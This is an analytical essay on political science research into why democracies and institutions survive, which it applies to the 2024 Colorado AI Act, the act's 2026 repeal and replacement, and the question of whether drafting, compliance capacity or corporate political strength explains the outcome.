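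Poor democracies were much more likely to collapse than richer ones. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) puts the expected life of a democracy at about 8 years where yearly income per head was below $1,000, and at 18 years where it was between $1,001 and $2,000. No democracy collapsed in a country with an income per head above $6,055. These incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. Expected life is the inverse of the yearly chance of collapse, so that chance was about 12.5% in the poorest group and 5.6% in the next. At those rates, 26% of the poorest democracies would last ten years, compared with 56% of the slightly richer ones.

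Wealth helped democracies survive, but the 1996 study found that dictatorships were about as likely to become democracies at one income level as at another. An institution can therefore begin in conditions where it will probably not last.

Przeworski and colleagues name six conditions that help a country to be a democracy next year: being one already, affluence, growth with moderate inflation, declining inequality, a favourable international climate and parliamentary institutions. Of these, people writing a constitution can directly choose only parliamentary institutions. In a parliamentary system, the government needs the continuing support of a legislative majority, while a president usually serves a fixed term with or without the legislature's support. Parliamentary democracies lasted longer than presidential ones in data covering 50 parliamentary and 46 presidential systems.

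Countries did not adopt their constitutions at random, and the ones that chose presidents may have been more likely to lose their democracies anyway. This makes the comparison weaker evidence that design matters than it first appears.

### When conditions choose the institution

Przeworski developed this objection in *Institutions Matter?* (2004). He starts from two claims that many researchers accept together. The first is that institutions influence what people do and so affect results. The second is that institutions are endogenous, meaning that their form and how they work depend on the conditions in which they arise and survive.

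The two claims are hard to combine. In an extreme case, institutions can survive in a country only if they keep its powerful groups in power. The country's conditions then determine the institution, which only passes on their effect. Even in less extreme cases, if each institution exists only where conditions suit it, researchers never see two different institutions under the same conditions, so they cannot tell whether the institution or the conditions produced the result. To find out, they would need to know how the same country would have done in the same year with a different institution, which nobody can observe.

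In *The Last Instance*, Przeworski explains the problem with a basketball game. The rules are the same for everyone and the referee is impartial, but one team's players are seven feet tall and the other's are barely five. The tall team will win. Someone could suggest lowering one of the baskets, but if tall people decide the rules, they will refuse.

In the game, equal rules give unequal results when players have different resources, which is also the complaint about imposing the same duties on large and small companies. A separate problem is that the players with the most resources may also control the rules, so a better rule may have no chance of being adopted.

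The effect of a reform can depend on conditions in the same way. Przeworski gives the example of making judges independent of politicians in a country that pays judges badly. When politicians control the judges, they take a share of the bribes. Once the judges are independent, people can bribe them one at a time and for less. The same could happen to an independent AI regulator whose inspectors earn far less than the people they inspect.

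Differences in how well regimes survive crises can distort comparisons of their economic growth. In a hypothetical group of 50 democracies and 50 dictatorships, every economy grows by 4% a year, or shrinks by 2% in a crisis. A crisis hits ten of each. The ten dictatorships survive, but the ten democracies collapse and researchers record them as dictatorships. The 40 remaining democracies then average 4% growth and the 60 dictatorships average 2%, so democracy appears to double the growth rate even though the example assumes it has no effect.

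*Institutions Matter?* lists five biases that can distort comparisons like this one. The right-hand column of the table adds a possible equivalent for AI rules.

| Bias | Democracies and dictatorships | AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline difference | The democracies might have done better even as dictatorships | Companies under a strict rule may have been safer before it |
| Effect of the treatment on the treated | Democracy might affect the present dictatorships differently from the present democracies | Audits may help companies that volunteer for them and do little for the rest |
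| Post-treatment effect | A change of regime may change other things that affect growth | A licensing law may also drive some developers abroad |
| Distance effect | The closest match for a rich democracy may be a much poorer dictatorship | The closest match for a leading developer may be a far smaller one |
| Aggregate effect | If one country changed regime, others might perform differently | If every state passed the same law, companies could not avoid it by moving |

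Przeworski advises repeating the analysis under different assumptions about these biases. If the results agree, they are at least robust. If they differ, he thinks researchers have to admit they do not know the answer.

Researchers can occasionally use history to isolate an institution's effects. *The Last Instance* describes a study of India by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer. As the British conquered the country, they left tax collection to landlords in some periods and dealt with villages or individual peasants in others, so a district's tax system depended largely on when the British arrived. Banerjee and Iyer compared neighbouring districts with different systems and could attribute later differences in development to the systems themselves. The delay in Sarbanes-Oxley's control audits for small companies gave economists a similar opportunity.

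Conditions also do not fully determine institutions. Przeworski compared the limits on executive power in 186 countries when each entered the data, often at independence, and at the last date available. Of the 58 countries that started with the weakest limits, 26 ended with strong ones, and 11 of the 46 that started with the strongest ended with weak ones. The correlation between the limits at the two dates was only 0.26. But changes between democracy and dictatorship were rarer. Of the 135 countries in the earlier research, 100 kept the same type of regime throughout.

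### Constitutions, wealth and history

In *Constitutions and Democratic Breakdowns* (2006), Adserà and Boix estimated how much constitutions and social conditions each raise or lower a democracy's risk of breaking down. They tested both together in a statistical model, using data on sovereign countries from the mid-19th century to the end of the 20th. Changing the constitution had only a small to moderate effect.

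In their explanation, the losers of an election will wait for the next one if the winner's policies do them little harm, but may try to seize power if the policies do them great harm. If a new government's taxes would take $1 billion from its opponents and a coup would cost them $3 billion, they put up with the taxes. If the taxes would take $5 billion, they might attempt the coup. Where wealth is fairly equal and voters want similar things, almost any constitution will survive. In a polarised country, strengthening the majority gives the minority more reason to rebel, while protecting the minority gives the majority a reason to overturn the constitution.

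Adserà and Boix found two exceptions. In developing countries, presidential democracies were less stable, and they argue that the danger is greatest where most wealth, such as farmland or mines, cannot be moved. A president there can seize assets, reward supporters and weaken the opposition. A prime minister who tried this could lose the legislature's support and be removed from office. The second exception is federalism, which makes democracies more durable. Losing a national election matters less because regional governments decide more of the policies that matter to people, and regions tend to be less divided than the whole country. Dividing power also leaves each politician less to seize.

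Researchers still dispute the result for presidential systems. Adserà and Boix acknowledge that José Antonio Cheibub, one of Przeworski's co-authors in 1996, later concluded that these systems do no harm. In his view, they were more common in countries prone to dictatorship for other reasons. If he is right, the advantage of parliamentary systems reflects a baseline difference between countries.

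Other researchers raise the same doubt about income. *Income and Democracy* (2009) notes that a third factor may determine both a country's political regime and its potential for growth. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, Acemoglu and colleagues (2007) controlled for lasting differences between countries, such as their history, and found that high income neither causes democracy nor prevents its fall. On this view, a country with a long history of limited government tends to become rich and stay democratic, but extra income would not protect a democracy without that history.

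In the *Journal of Democracy* in 2022, Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao argued that wealthy democracies would almost always survive, even when elected leaders eroded democratic norms, and Yascha Mounk replied that the danger was real. Counting collapses cannot settle this disagreement, because a democracy can become much weaker without ending.

The evidence that conditions matter is stronger than the evidence about which ones do. Börzel similarly found that the quality of a state's bureaucracy predicted its compliance with EU law, while income per head did not. The constitution also matters, but mostly in combination with the conditions around it.

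### Colorado's AI Act from 2024 to 2026

Colorado passed a demanding AI law and replaced it before any company had to comply. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on 17 May 2024. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job, a home, a loan or medical care. According to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*, companies that used such systems would have had to assess their impact, set up governance programmes, notify the people affected and disclose how they guarded against discrimination.

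Soon after the signing, Polis and the AI industry said the law went too far. The state delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued, arguing that designing a model is protected speech and that the law would force it to redesign its product to suit Colorado's idea of fairness. The US Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) reports that the court suspended enforcement three days later, at the joint request of xAI and the state's Attorney General.

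The replacement then took two weeks. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, lists the bill as under deliberation on 1 May and passed on 12 May. Polis signed it on 14 May, almost exactly two years after signing the original.

The new law, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not require companies to assess impacts or run a risk management programme. A company must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the software's part in it. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person with the power to change the decision.

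The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) explains that a company deciding whether a review is reasonable may consider the review's cost, the availability of qualified staff and the possible harm to the person. A bank with a large lending department will find it hard to refuse a review because of cost or staffing, but a lender with three employees may succeed. The duty becomes lighter as capacity falls. But a company that refuses has to support its decision with specific evidence, which a small firm may also struggle to produce.

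As of December 2026, the law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order still restricts its enforcement while litigation continues.

### Drafting, ability or political strength

The original law's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, gave some support to the view that he had drafted it badly. He called it "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Colorado had also borrowed its approach from the EU. That was probably not the main problem, because the EU postponed its own version too, but Przeworski cites research which found that transplanted legal systems work less well than home-grown ones.

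The changes seem to reduce what the law requires more than they correct its wording. The new version still depends on a vague test, whether software "materially influences" a decision, much like the one in New York City's bias audit law. The Attorney General needed several drafts of his rules to explain it. A constitutional flaw would be a more serious drafting error, but the court suspended enforcement because both sides asked it to, so the suspension is little evidence of whether xAI's arguments were right.

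There is even less evidence that companies were unable to comply. None had to, so there is no record of which ones would have succeeded. The state also did not estimate what its later rules would cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative analysis of those rules.

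Legislators also dropped the original law's exemption for small businesses. If they had mainly worried that small firms could not cope, they would more likely have widened it. They may have thought any firm could afford the new duties, since posting a notice costs much less than assessing a system's impact. Switching to cheaper duties would be a sensible response to limited capacity, but limited capacity does not explain why the state also removed impact assessments for its largest companies.

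The third possibility is that the law fell because the companies it covered were politically strong, meaning they could weaken, delay or block a rule. Political strength is different from the capacity to comply, although the same money can pay for both. Suppose a large company would spend $500,000 a year on compliance for ten years, or $5 million in all. A $2 million lawsuit with an even chance of ending the rule would save it $2.5 million in compliance costs on average, so the suit is worth bringing. A small firm that would spend $20,000 a year would save only $100,000 on average, too little to justify suing alone. A thousand such firms could share the cost through a trade association for $2,000 each, if they can agree on who pays.

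The timing fits this explanation. Earlier attempts to amend the law had failed, but a replacement passed within five weeks of the lawsuit by xAI, which could have afforded to comply. National Law Review concludes that the lawsuit appears to have influenced the new law at least in part. The replacement removed the duties on discrimination that were central to xAI's complaint.

However, lawmakers had been trying to revise the law since 2024, so the lawsuit cannot explain why they wanted to change it. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the new version's content to a bipartisan legislative committee's report. The Trump administration also had its own reasons to oppose state AI laws, and an executive order had already singled out Colorado's. The state therefore faced opposition from both a company and the federal government, and the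 evidence does not separate their effects.

Testimony at a Senate hearing on 5 May suggests that the replacement bill was more a compromise than a victory for industry. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026), 23 people testified. Twelve supported the bill, ten wanted amendments, one was neutral and nobody opposed it outright. The supporters included the state's technology association, but also the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability rights coalition. Those asking for changes included the state's Chamber of Commerce, two labour organisations and Consumer Reports. Some of the civil society groups may have accepted the bill because they expected to lose everything otherwise, but their testimony alone is not enough to establish this.

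Businesses did not get everything they wanted afterwards either. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked for the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar pressure from technology and banking groups. The Attorney General's October draft kept the January date, and he offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The request for more time may have reflected a real lack of capacity, because he adopted the rules 43 days before the law was due to start.

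Political strength still explains more of what happened in Colorado than inability to comply does, because the company that sued could easily have complied, and companies of every size got lighter duties. The drafting also contributed, because the law was so broad that employers, lenders, landlords and insurers all had a reason to object at the same time. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) contrasts this breadth with frontier laws like California's SB 53. That law took effect on schedule, and most of the few very rich companies it covered already met the duty it imposed.

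The next year or two will better test whether the problem was bad drafting or political strength. The state has now removed the duties xAI objected to, so the narrower law should survive if drafting was the problem. Political strength becomes the more likely explanation if companies keep suing and asking for delays. Publishing cost estimates and lobbying records would help distinguish the two.

### Which rules survive to be studied

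If companies can remove the rules they most dislike, the rules that remain are a biased sample. If companies would obey ten demanding laws half the time and ten undemanding ones 90% of the time, average compliance would be 70%. If they get eight of the demanding laws repealed before those laws take effect, average compliance with the other twelve would be about 83%. Companies would be no more law-abiding than before, and the repealed laws may be the ones that could have reduced the most harm.

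Capacity can therefore affect a rule in two opposite ways. Rich companies are better able to follow the rules that survive, but also better able to defeat demanding ones. A study that looks only at rules in force will show only the first effect. This applies to California's law too, because its early record comes from companies that might have fought a stricter one.

A law can also survive with little enforcement. For the financial year ending in mid-2027, Colorado's legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 and assumed that it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, so the appropriation is little more than two maximum fines. Until 2030, a company that unknowingly breaks the law for the first time will usually get 60 days to correct the problem before the state can sue. In the simple model of compliance, both *p* and *S* are then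 close to zero, and a company that would rather ignore the law has little need to seek its repeal.

Repealing Colorado's original law may also change less than it seems to. The new law prevents software developers and their customers from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination onto each other. Mondaq expects many of them to keep assessing their systems anyway, to show that they took reasonable care. If so, some of the original law's effects will outlast it, at least among companies with enough money and legal advice to worry about being sued.

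### Where the comparison with democracies fails

People who reject a democracy can overthrow both it and the courts and police that enforce its laws. A company that rejects an AI rule can lobby, sue, leave the state or ignore the rule, but only a legislature, a court or a government can end it. The rule's survival therefore depends as much on conditions in those bodies as on conditions in the regulated companies. For example, a poor state with a determined legislature might keep a rule that a rich state gives up.

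Losing also has different consequences for a company than for a political party. In Adserà and Boix's account, a party that loses an election has a reason to wait, because it may win the next one. A company has no regular chance to write the rules, but it can withdraw its product from one state and keep selling it in the others, which is much easier than emigrating is for most citizens. The wealth that matters most in AI, such as software and skilled staff, is also easier to move than farmland, so Adserà and Boix's warning about presidents who seize immobile wealth hardly applies to AI developers, except perhaps to their data centres.

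It is also harder to tell when a rule has ended than when a democracy has. Przeworski and colleagues could classify each country as a democracy or a dictatorship in a given year. Colorado's AI Act could count as a law that ended after two years or as one that survived a large amendment. Researchers would find AI laws fragile if they used the first description and durable if they used the second.

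Above all, AI rules are too new for anyone to estimate how long they last. The research on democracies covers thousands of country-years, whereas New York City has enforced its bias audit law for less than three and a half years and California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months. Even if both laws lasted for decades, two cases would be too few to show whether design or conditions had kept them in force. To find out, researchers would need to compare several states that adopted the same text under different conditions, or different texts under similar conditions, and include the bills that failed and the laws that never took effect.
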